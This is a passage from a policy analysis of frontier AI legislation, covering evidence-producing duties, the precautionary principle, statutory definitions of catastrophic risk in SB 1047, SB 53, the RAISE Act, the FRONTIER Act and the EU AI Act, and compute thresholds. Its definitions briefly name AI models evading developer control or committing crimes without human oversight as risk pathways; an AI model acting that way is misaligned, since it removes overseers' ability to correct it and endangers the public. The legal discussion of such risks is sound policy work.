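This is evidence that delay can be harmful, but it is poor evidence of how often, because the danger turned out to be real in each of these cases. A fair test would also count the technologies that people feared but that proved harmless, where delay would have saved money. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that the early design choices that left the internet insecure made a global open network possible. A strict security law in 1976 might have prevented a good deal of crime, but it might also have prevented much of the internet's development.

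### Duties that produce evidence

If waiting doesn't reliably bring evidence, a legislature can require somebody to produce it. Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives for laws of this kind, none of which depends on knowing in advance which risk is the serious one:

- The government sets up an AI institute to study risks, evaluate systems and collect good practice.
- Developers register their frontier models, including ones they never release. They also document each model's intended uses and basic features, and the computing resources they use.
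- Developers assess risks themselves, obtain an independent assessment, and report on their plans for reducing risk. They monitor what happens after release, describe their security measures in general terms, and state whether they have procedures for shutting a system down.
- The public can see redacted versions of these documents and the authorities can see all of them. A court can compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
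- Developers report substantial incidents, the law protects and rewards whistleblowers, and AI-generated content carries a label.

The item on shutdown shows how light some of these duties are. Casper and colleagues would require developers only to say whether they have a way to shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 required them to have one. They expect disclosure to give companies a strong reason to create a shutdown procedure, because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain a written admission that they have none. The same pressure could lead companies to write bland documents that admit nothing, so Casper and colleagues want outside assessors and courts to examine the documents.

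In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of the fifteen objectives and partly met five, and that the United States had fully met one, the creation of a government institute. The state laws on frontier models came after that assessment.

The two camps are closer on duties of this kind than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 paper by Bommasani and colleagues favoured more transparency, early-warning systems and reports of harm after release, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The California report, which shares several authors with it, recommends disclosure, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful events. All three texts call for governments to learn more, and quickly, and none defends an indefinite wait. But the 2024 paper mostly recommends research, meetings and further study of what developers should disclose,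 while Casper and colleagues want legal duties now. They argue that the paper's milestones, such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, are so vague that existing reports arguably meet them already.

Evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it. The 2024 paper's best idea addresses this problem with a "blueprint" that sets out in advance which response should follow each condition. Hypothetically, a law could require a developer to restrict who can use a model if the model defeats a well-defended practice network in more than half of its attempts. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about whether a model will reach that threshold in one year or in twenty.

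Such a rule leaves open whether a release can go ahead when evidence is missing. The first *International AI Safety Report* describes two designs. In one, new evidence of risk triggers safeguards, so a release goes ahead while the risk is unknown. In the other, the developer must supply evidence of safety before release.

### The precautionary principle and the Collingridge dilemma

Environmental lawyers have argued about that choice for decades under the name of the *precautionary principle*. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rule is modest because it removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't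 require anyone to act. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology.

The standard criticism, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong version forbids every course of action, including the regulation it calls for, because regulation also creates risks. A rule that holds back an AI model may also hold back a medical discovery, or a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do, and nobody can prove beforehand that it won't. The Rio version avoids this contradiction by requiring that measures be cost-effective, but governments then need the estimates of probability and harm that the principle seemed to let them do without.

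The *Collingridge dilemma* is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. The early internet fits this description well.

Critics reply that both halves are too absolute. People sometimes foresee the need. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway note in a passage Casper and colleagues quote. Societies also sometimes regain control late. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in all new cars from 1968, after cars had shaped the country for half a century. Bommasani and colleagues cite a federal estimate that belts have since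 saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, because a decision-maker who expects to be wrong should make sure that mistakes are easy to discover and correct.

### A ten-year example

As with the earlier example of a biological attack, the numbers here are assumptions. A law costs $0.2 billion a year, and there is a 10 percent chance that the pathway it addresses is real. If so, the law avoids $3 billion of harm a year. After one year, everybody learns whether the pathway is real. The legislature has three options over ten years:

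- **Enact a law now that nobody can repeal.** Each year it avoids an expected $0.3 billion of harm (10 percent of $3 billion) and costs $0.2 billion. The net gain is $0.1 billion a year, or $1.0 billion over the decade.
- **Wait a year.** The first year brings no cost and no protection. If the pathway proves real, the legislature enacts the law and gains $2.8 billion a year for nine years, or $25.2 billion. There is a 10 percent chance of that, so the expected value is $2.52 billion.
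- **Enact a law now and repeal it if the danger proves unreal.** This brings the first year's $0.1 billion as well as the $2.52 billion, or $2.62 billion in all.

A permanent law is by far the worst option. Nine times out of ten, it keeps costing money for nine years after everyone knows it is useless. Anyone who expects a law to be permanent therefore has good reason to wait for more evidence. But if the legislature will repeal the law if it proves useless, passing it now is slightly better than waiting.

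That narrow lead of $0.1 billion disappears if the chance that the pathway is real falls below about 6.7 percent, because the law's first year then costs more than it saves. It also disappears if companies must spend more than $0.1 billion upfront on compliance systems, or if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the legislature keeps the law after learning it is useless. Legislatures do keep useless laws in force, which is the usual argument for an expiry date.

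The value of waiting also depends on how quickly the legislature acts. The $2.52 billion figure assumes that it acts as soon as the danger is confirmed. If drafting and negotiation take two more years, waiting is worth $1.96 billion.

For simplicity, the example also assumes that learning is perfect, that a dollar in ten years is worth as much as a dollar today, and that society recovers from each year's losses. Changing the first or last assumption can reverse the order.

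| Case (expected net value in $ billion) | Permanent law now | Wait for the truth | Law now, repealed if unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.00 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| 5% chance that the pathway is real | −0.50 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| The truth takes five years | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| The truth takes eight years | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| The truth takes one year with a law, five without | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.62 |
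| Possible irreversible catastrophe in the first year | 1.00 | 0.52 | 2.62 |

Of the options, waiting suffers most from slow learning. If the truth takes more than about six and a half years to emerge, even a permanent law is better than waiting. The fifth row quantifies Casper and colleagues' argument. If the truth emerges because of reporting duties, the gap between acting and waiting grows from $0.1 billion to $1.22 billion, even though the law provides no more protection than before.

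The last row assumes that, if the pathway is real, a year without the law carries a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion and that no later law can undo. The expected loss in the first year is 10 percent × 2 percent × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Only the first year differs, because in later years all three options give the same protection if the pathway is real. The table adds the $2 billion to the cost of waiting, which then ranks last of the three.

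There is some reason to doubt this result. The 2 percent and the trillion dollars are not based on measurements, and using 0.2 percent instead would restore the original order. Calculations with tiny chances of enormous losses can justify almost any precaution, which is a version of Sunstein's complaint. A law can also do harm that repeal would not undo, such as driving researchers or open-weight developers out of the country for good in its first year.

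### What a year's delay costs if AI moves fast or slowly

In the example, a year's delay saves $0.2 billion in costs but gives up $0.3 billion of expected protection. People who disagree about the pace of AI disagree about the protection figure and about how much they would learn by waiting a year.

Bengio and colleagues consider a wide range of outcomes plausible for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent rate. It could also accelerate dramatically, for example because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

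Under the slow forecast, next year's models are much like this year's. The harm at stake in the first year stays at $3 billion if the pathway is real, so delay costs the same net $0.1 billion as before. Learning also gets easier, because researchers have time to catch up when models change little, and a year without a catastrophe provides some evidence about the risk in the next.

Under the fast forecast, the harm at stake grows while the legislature waits. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which is at least a threefold rise. If the possible harm also tripled, an assumption made only for illustration, the law would avoid an expected $0.9 billion in harm in its first year, and delay would cost a net $0.7 billion instead of $0.1 billion. This assumes only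 that the recent pace continues, and acceleration would raise the cost of delay.

Fast progress also makes evidence outdated. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, and by that autumn its leaders had decided that they could not wait for the next edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. If a legislature waits a year for a careful study, few people may still use the models it covers.

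Falling costs make it riskier to delay a law. Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability which is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which puts it within reach of many more people. His figure may be high. He puts improvements in algorithms at about 400 percent a year, a fivefold gain, so a tenfold fall would also require the price of computing to halve within the year. But even a fivefold fall would matter for laws that regulate only a handful of large companies. Such laws can cover everyone who has a dangerous capability while only those companies have it, but a year or two later a legislature may have to regulate hundreds of smaller developers, some of them abroad.

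If the fast forecast is right, the right rules will change quickly along with the models, and a detailed technical standard may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Ball thinks it is impossible to predict what kind of governance advanced AI will need once it is established, partly because AI will change governments as well. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for early duties to test and report, which stay useful as models change, much more than the case for early rules about how developers must build their models.

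## How statutes define catastrophic risk

A law that requires developers to test for and report dangers has to specify which dangers it covers. US frontier laws do this by defining *catastrophic risk*, and most of their duties and powers depend on that definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, contains a typical definition.

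Under this bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage and losses of over $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

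- It gives assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

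To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet two separate conditions, one on the size of the harm and one on how it comes about. A model that evades its developer's control, for example, poses a catastrophic risk only if mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss could foreseeably follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the nearly identical Californian definition, puts the casualty threshold and the pathways in one list joined by "or", which wrongly suggests that any one item is enough.

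### What each element keeps out

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes those too remote to matter, but the bill sets no numerical threshold for either. In the earlier example of a biological attack, a model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 5 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. Lawyers could disagree about whether that increase is material, because it is small but the attack might kill a million people. The bill's standard for judging safeguards weighs probability and magnitude together, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require developers to do so.

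"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of how closely the model must be connected to the harm. On the same numbers, seven attacks would occur with the model for every five without it. If the law covered only attacks that would not have happened without the model, it would cover two of the seven. "Materially contribute" could cover all seven if the model gave each attacker real help.

Earlier drafts of other bills were narrower. One version of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model, which is close to a test of marginal risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Hardly any release would meet that test if judged in advance, because even a very dangerous model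 can make a catastrophe much more likely without making it probable.

The thresholds exclude nearly all the harm that AI has done so far, including deaths linked to chatbots. The billion dollars must be a loss of property. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts intangible property but not a fall in share value. That exclusion is sensible, because a company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion whenever its shares fall by 0.1 percent. It is less clear whether lost income counts. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, but much of that came from interrupted business. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. A court that read "damage to, or loss of, property" strictly might exclude much of this damage.

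The FRONTIER Act's list of pathways excludes some attacks that most people would call catastrophic. In 1995 a truck bomb made largely from fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. If a model guided someone through such an attack, the Act's definition would not apply, because a conventional bomb is not on its list of weapons and a human would be in charge. The list also omits most accidents. If a model operating a dam followed its instructions but made a mistake that flooded a town, it would not have evaded anyone's control, and its conduct would probably not amount to murder.

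### How the other texts differ

California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost the same words (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Their definitions differ more from SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Size of harm | How it comes about | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with little oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it without a covered model |
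| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss | "Expert-level" help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Excluded if available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but weapons help must be "not publicly available", and cyber weapons count | As in SB 53 |
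| EU AI Act | "Significant impact", with no number | Open-ended | No express exclusion |

"Expert-level" refers to the quality of a model's help and "not publicly available" to its scarcity, so help can meet one standard without meeting the other. A model that corrects a beginner's laboratory technique, as a good supervisor would, gives expert-level assistance even if every method is in a textbook. If it reveals one obscure but crucial fact in an otherwise mediocre answer, it gives assistance that is not publicly available. The state wording, "expert-level", fits the know-how problem better, since the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial had equipment and the internet and still mostly failed.

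The federal weapons pathway also has a gap. If someone releases a free model that helps with weapons, every later developer could argue that the same help is now publicly available. The exclusion for public information prevents this argument because it does not count what other foundation models provide, but the weapons pathway has no such wording.

The federal FRONTIER Act would cover more cyberattacks than the California and New York laws do. The state laws count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they exclude a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, unless the model also evades control. The federal bill would cover that attack if the model's help amounted to a cyber weapon, a term the bill doesn't define. Leaving out human-directed attacks is probably the most important omission in the state laws,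 because the evidence for catastrophic risk is strongest for cyberattacks.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) gave no figure for "mass casualties" in its definition of "critical harm", so a developer could not have known whether 20 deaths were enough. It set the financial threshold at $500 million, half of today's figure, and adjusted it yearly for inflation. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such adjustment. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed threshold of $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047 also covered crimes of gross negligence, so it might have applied to the flooded town.

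Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or financial damage, and the harm need not come from a single incident.

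The Act also uses the term to identify the models with the strictest duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, notes that exceeding the Act's compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to fall in this class. The European Commission can also designate a model based on factors such as its test results and number of users. A model can therefore be labeled "with systemic risk" before anyone has identified a particular way it could do harm. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, is more concrete and names four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which US frontier laws do not list.

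### Hard cases

Suppose criminals use one model to attack 400 hospitals over a year, destroying an average of $3 million in data and equipment at each. The damage totals $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. Whether the attacks meet it together depends on whether they count as "a single incident", which neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines. They probably would if one piece of malware spread to all 400 hospitals, but probably not if 400 gangs worked separately.

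Insurers have long had to decide whether linked events count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether two planes had caused one "occurrence" or two. In 2004 juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on their policies. SB 1047 dealt with this problem better because it counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. A new bill could add together losses from the same software flaw or the same campaign within, say, a year.

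A model might collect public facts from fifty scientific papers, discard the wrong ones and arrange the rest into a usable plan that is not itself public. To use the exclusion for public information under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to show that people could find the information in "substantially similar form". A set of instructions is arguably in a very different form from fifty scattered papers, so the exclusion probably would not apply and the risk would count.

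SB 1047 had no such phrase. Its exclusion covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably access from sources other than a covered model, including smaller AI models. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that these smaller models already made nearly all available information accessible to ordinary people. On that reading, the exclusion was so wide that a covered model would almost have had to do "novel intellectual labor" to fall outside it. Under the later texts, information available from other foundation models doesn't count, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. This also reduces the problem of small increases in risk compounding from one release to the next.

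Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else removes the safeguards, and a third person uses the modified copy to plan an attack. SB 1047 expressly covered modified copies, up to a limit on fine-tuning. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't mention modified copies but reach much the same result. Both define deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying, and people have removed safeguards from open models so often that a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. The original developer's release could therefore materially contribute to the harm.

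The stranger could instead train a much smaller model on the frontier model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The small model may be just as useful for one dangerous task, but if it stays below 10^26 operations it is not a frontier model, and an incident involving only that model falls outside the definition.

The US definitions apply to incidents, so they would not cover slow harm, such as AI gradually putting millions of people out of work or concentrating an industry in two companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, took a different approach. Its "adverse AI incidents" include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) in Reason, a magazine that opposed the bill.

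Slow harms are a poor fit for a law on catastrophic AI risk, even though they may turn out to be worse than many sudden ones. A developer can't test a model before release for its effect on the labor market, and a better safeguard on the model is unlikely to be the remedy. Competition law, employment law and taxes act on these harms more directly. Leaving out slow physical harm is harder to defend, such as when a model corrupts a medicine's quality records and poisons 60 people over eighteen months. A drafter could cover such cases by replacing "single incident" with "single incident or continuing course of conduct".

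A near miss can involve a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns what could foreseeably happen and doesn't require harm to occur. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed. That doesn't settle whether any of the models involved posed a catastrophic risk. The developer of the July agents would have to ask what they could have done to a target whose failure kills people, and whether that was a material possibility. Whether it must report the near miss depends on the separate definition of a critical safety incident.

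### The dispute over the numbers

The thresholds drew little public attention until October 2026, when Politico obtained the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of it causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

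Critics said Anthropic's draft bill set the threshold too high. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* described the approach as lax. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* noted that reporters considered the figures high and that the draft was written by a company it would regulate. Anthropic called its policies "sensible".

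Two of these complaints are weaker than they look. California had enacted the figures a year before Anthropic's draft, so they did not originate with the draft. And a government could act before anyone was hurt, though the headline about 50 deaths could suggest otherwise. It would have to show a risk of that many deaths or serious injuries.

The serious objection to the threshold is that a model likely to kill 40 people is plainly dangerous, yet the law would treat it like a harmless one. Defenders can answer that the threshold only limits special duties and powers. Murder, negligence and fraud remain illegal below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable state laws. Congress can also deal with smaller harms in other bills, such as the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would let people sue developers over harms that, Reason reports, include emotional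 distress. Without some threshold, every frontier developer would have to assess its models for every way a product can injure someone.

This answer works better for duties than for powers. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft would also bar every federal department, agency and officer except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model. If Commerce can act only above the threshold, no one in the federal government could suspend a model that might kill 40 people. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is narrower. It covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it seems to allow restrictions on other legal grounds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

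*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, suggests that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors set the thresholds about as low as they thought they could. The author was glad that there were any thresholds at all.

Lowering the casualty figure might also change less than critics expect. Before a release, a developer can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen but can't predict whether a resulting attack would kill 30 people or 300. A model that does help would be worrying at either threshold. The exact figure matters more for cyberattacks on businesses, where losses vary more continuously.

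#### Comparing 50 people with $1 billion

Regulators compare deaths with money by using the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the group would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies set their own values. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, and in its guidance it values a "serious" injury at 10.5 percent of the figure for a death, or about $1.4 million.

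| Harm | Value at the 2024 figure |
|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries | about $73 million |
| 51 deaths | about $700 million |
| 73 deaths | about $1 billion |
| Property threshold | more than $1 billion |

By this measure, the casualty threshold that critics attack is the lower of the two. The property threshold would have to fall to about $700 million to match 51 deaths. The gap is far wider for injuries, because 51 serious injuries meet the threshold even though they are valued at about a fourteenth of the property damage required. Legislators may well want to protect people more than property, but the statutes don't explain the ratio. They also don't define "serious injury", and a broad reading would lower the casualty threshold much further.

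### A closed list or an open standard

The definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use a *closed list*, so a harm that arises in any other way doesn't count, however large it is. SB 1047 added an *open standard* to its list, covering "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which would probably have included the truck bomb. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was also open. It covered models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and used the words "such as by" to introduce weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control as examples.

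A closed list of harms is easier to comply with than an open-ended one. A developer can test a model's laboratory knowledge, its ability to hack simulated networks and whether it evades oversight, then show a regulator the results, but it can't test for "other grave harms". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies do more than it requires out of caution, others do too little by mistake and face punishment, and both sides spend money on litigation. The paper is discussing which models a law covers, but the point applies equally to which harms it covers.

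The case for an open standard is that legislators are bad at predicting how a new technology will go wrong. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation opposes writing today's technical standards into law because they will go out of date. A list of pathways should go out of date more slowly, because in ten years people will still want to prevent biological attacks. But a list can omit a danger from the start, as the state laws omitted attacks directed by a human hacker.

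Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that some senators were debating whether to go further and let the Secretary of Commerce request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a "duty of care". Courts have been able to apply that kind of standard to doctors and manufacturers for generations because they had many past cases and settled professional customs to compare with, but there are few of either for frontier developers.

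A law can define catastrophic risk differently for different purposes. A closed list is fairer for fines and emergency orders, since a company should know in advance what would justify suspending its product. An open clause does little harm where a company only has to look for other severe risks and describe any it finds. The EU's Code of Practice works roughly like this, with four named risks and a process for identifying others.

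A legislature could also let an agency add pathways by regulation, although regulations are easier to challenge in court than statutes. None of the American texts does this. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers. Neither provision covers the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding a pathway would take a new law.

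## Which developers and models a law should cover

Once a legislature has defined the dangers, it has to decide who must look for them. A law is *over-inclusive* if it covers developers or models that don't pose the risk, and *under-inclusive* if it misses some of the dangerous ones it was written for. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on harmless models and adds that it weakens rules meant for exceptional cases.

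Nobody can observe risk directly, so every coverage test relies on a proxy: training compute, cost, test results, company size, or how people use the model. Every proxy covers some low-risk models and misses some dangerous ones, and raising a threshold mostly reduces the first error by increasing the second.

Deciding which models to cover is difficult partly because "frontier" can mean two things. Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguished models at the leading edge of the field from models above a fixed level of risk. These are the same models at first, but a model that can help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, when it is nowhere near the leading edge. Toner and Fist thought the leading-edge meaning was more feasible for regulation because they wanted governments to see new capabilities early. That meaning suits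 a duty to test and report much better than it suits a law meant to control dangerous models for as long as people use them.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count.

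| Hypothetical model | Training compute | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same model after reinforcement learning worth another 10% | about 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, some written by a stronger model | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

*Reinforcement learning* is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. It changes the result in the second row because the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that about 99 percent of training compute once went into the initial stage,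 but that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent.

Other choices about what to count could also decide a close case. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. If the first model in the table had to repeat 5 percent of its training, and the repeated work counted, it would reach 1.008 × 10^26 operations before any reinforcement learning. Or suppose a stronger model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 6 trillion of the small model's training tokens. Writing them would take about two operations per parameter per token, or 4.8 × 10^24 in all. If that work counted towards the small model, its total would be 1.08 × 10^25, slightly above the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could answer such questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another even though both laws set the same threshold.

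The FRONTIER Act may also cover companies that fine-tune other people's models. Its count of training operations includes "the original training run", but the definition doesn't specify who must have carried out that run. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has therefore arguably trained a frontier model, which would make it a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, but the start-up can't be sure it would. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning alone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million (*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*).

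*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists six advantages of using training compute as the test: it tracks performance, no developer can train a model without it, it is objective, developers can estimate it beforehand, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. Being able to estimate compute beforehand matters most for loss of control, since the prototype behind the July 2026 break-in was still an internal model. Once a developer has chosen the number of parameters and tokens, it knows roughly whether the law will apply, which it couldn't know if the test were a benchmark score or a number of users.

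### How many models the thresholds catch

Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the figure of 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first to do so. More models have reached it since, and in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to forecast how many will. They projected the total computing power available for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

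| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, similarly counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will reach the higher threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

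All of these are estimates, since developers often don't publish their training compute. Kumar and Manning also warn that their data leave out less prominent models, which probably makes the forecasts too low, while some of the models they count will never be sold in the EU or the United States. The forecasts also count models, but the duties fall mostly on developers. If 80 models come from ten companies, a regulator has only ten companies to supervise. So a rising count is weaker evidence of over-inclusion than it looks, unless many of the new models come from new companies.

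Kumar and Manning expect that to happen to some extent. They also examine a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The workload for regulators would be predictable, but models would lose coverage as they age. If the largest run grows a hundredfold, a model that was once the most powerful in the world is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. A developer also couldn't be certain in advance whether its model would be covered, because a rival's next training run might raise the threshold.

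### Efficiency, distillation and thinking time

The main objection to using compute to decide which models a law covers is that it relies on two proxies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the model developer Cohere, criticizes both proxies. It reports that the small Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and credits such results to better data, training methods and model designs.

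The comparison exaggerates the problem a little. Small models are often trained on far more text, so the gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, which by the rule above gives 7 × 10^23 operations against 3.8 × 10^24, a factor of about five. Llama 3 was also seven months newer. Transformer defended thresholds by arguing that the most capable language models at any one time had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both points can be true, because compute was a good guide to which models were strongest in a given year but a poor guide to how capable a model trained with a fixed amount of it would be a few years later.

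Distillation is a harder problem because it breaks the link within a single generation of models. The 50-billion-parameter model in the earlier table learns from a stronger model's answers, so it benefits from training that somebody else paid for. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed that provision and a $100 million cost condition to align the law with California's.

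Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Transformer suggested that a law could also count the computation used to answer. But that amount depends on how customers use a model and how much they are willing to pay, so developers would lose the certainty that makes compute attractive as a threshold.

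Developers may also be tempted to stay just under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large sums into smaller ones. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could train on 37 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, add its reinforcement learning, and finish at 9.8 × 10^25. The model would probably lose very little performance. But this option is mainly open to developers close to the threshold. If a company competing for the lead had rivals training at ten times the limit, it would have to give up far more than three trillion tokens to stay under it.

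### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms and reply that the threshold should have a more limited role. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and say it should come with a way to update it. As in the two-step design described earlier, only the test results would justify a restriction.

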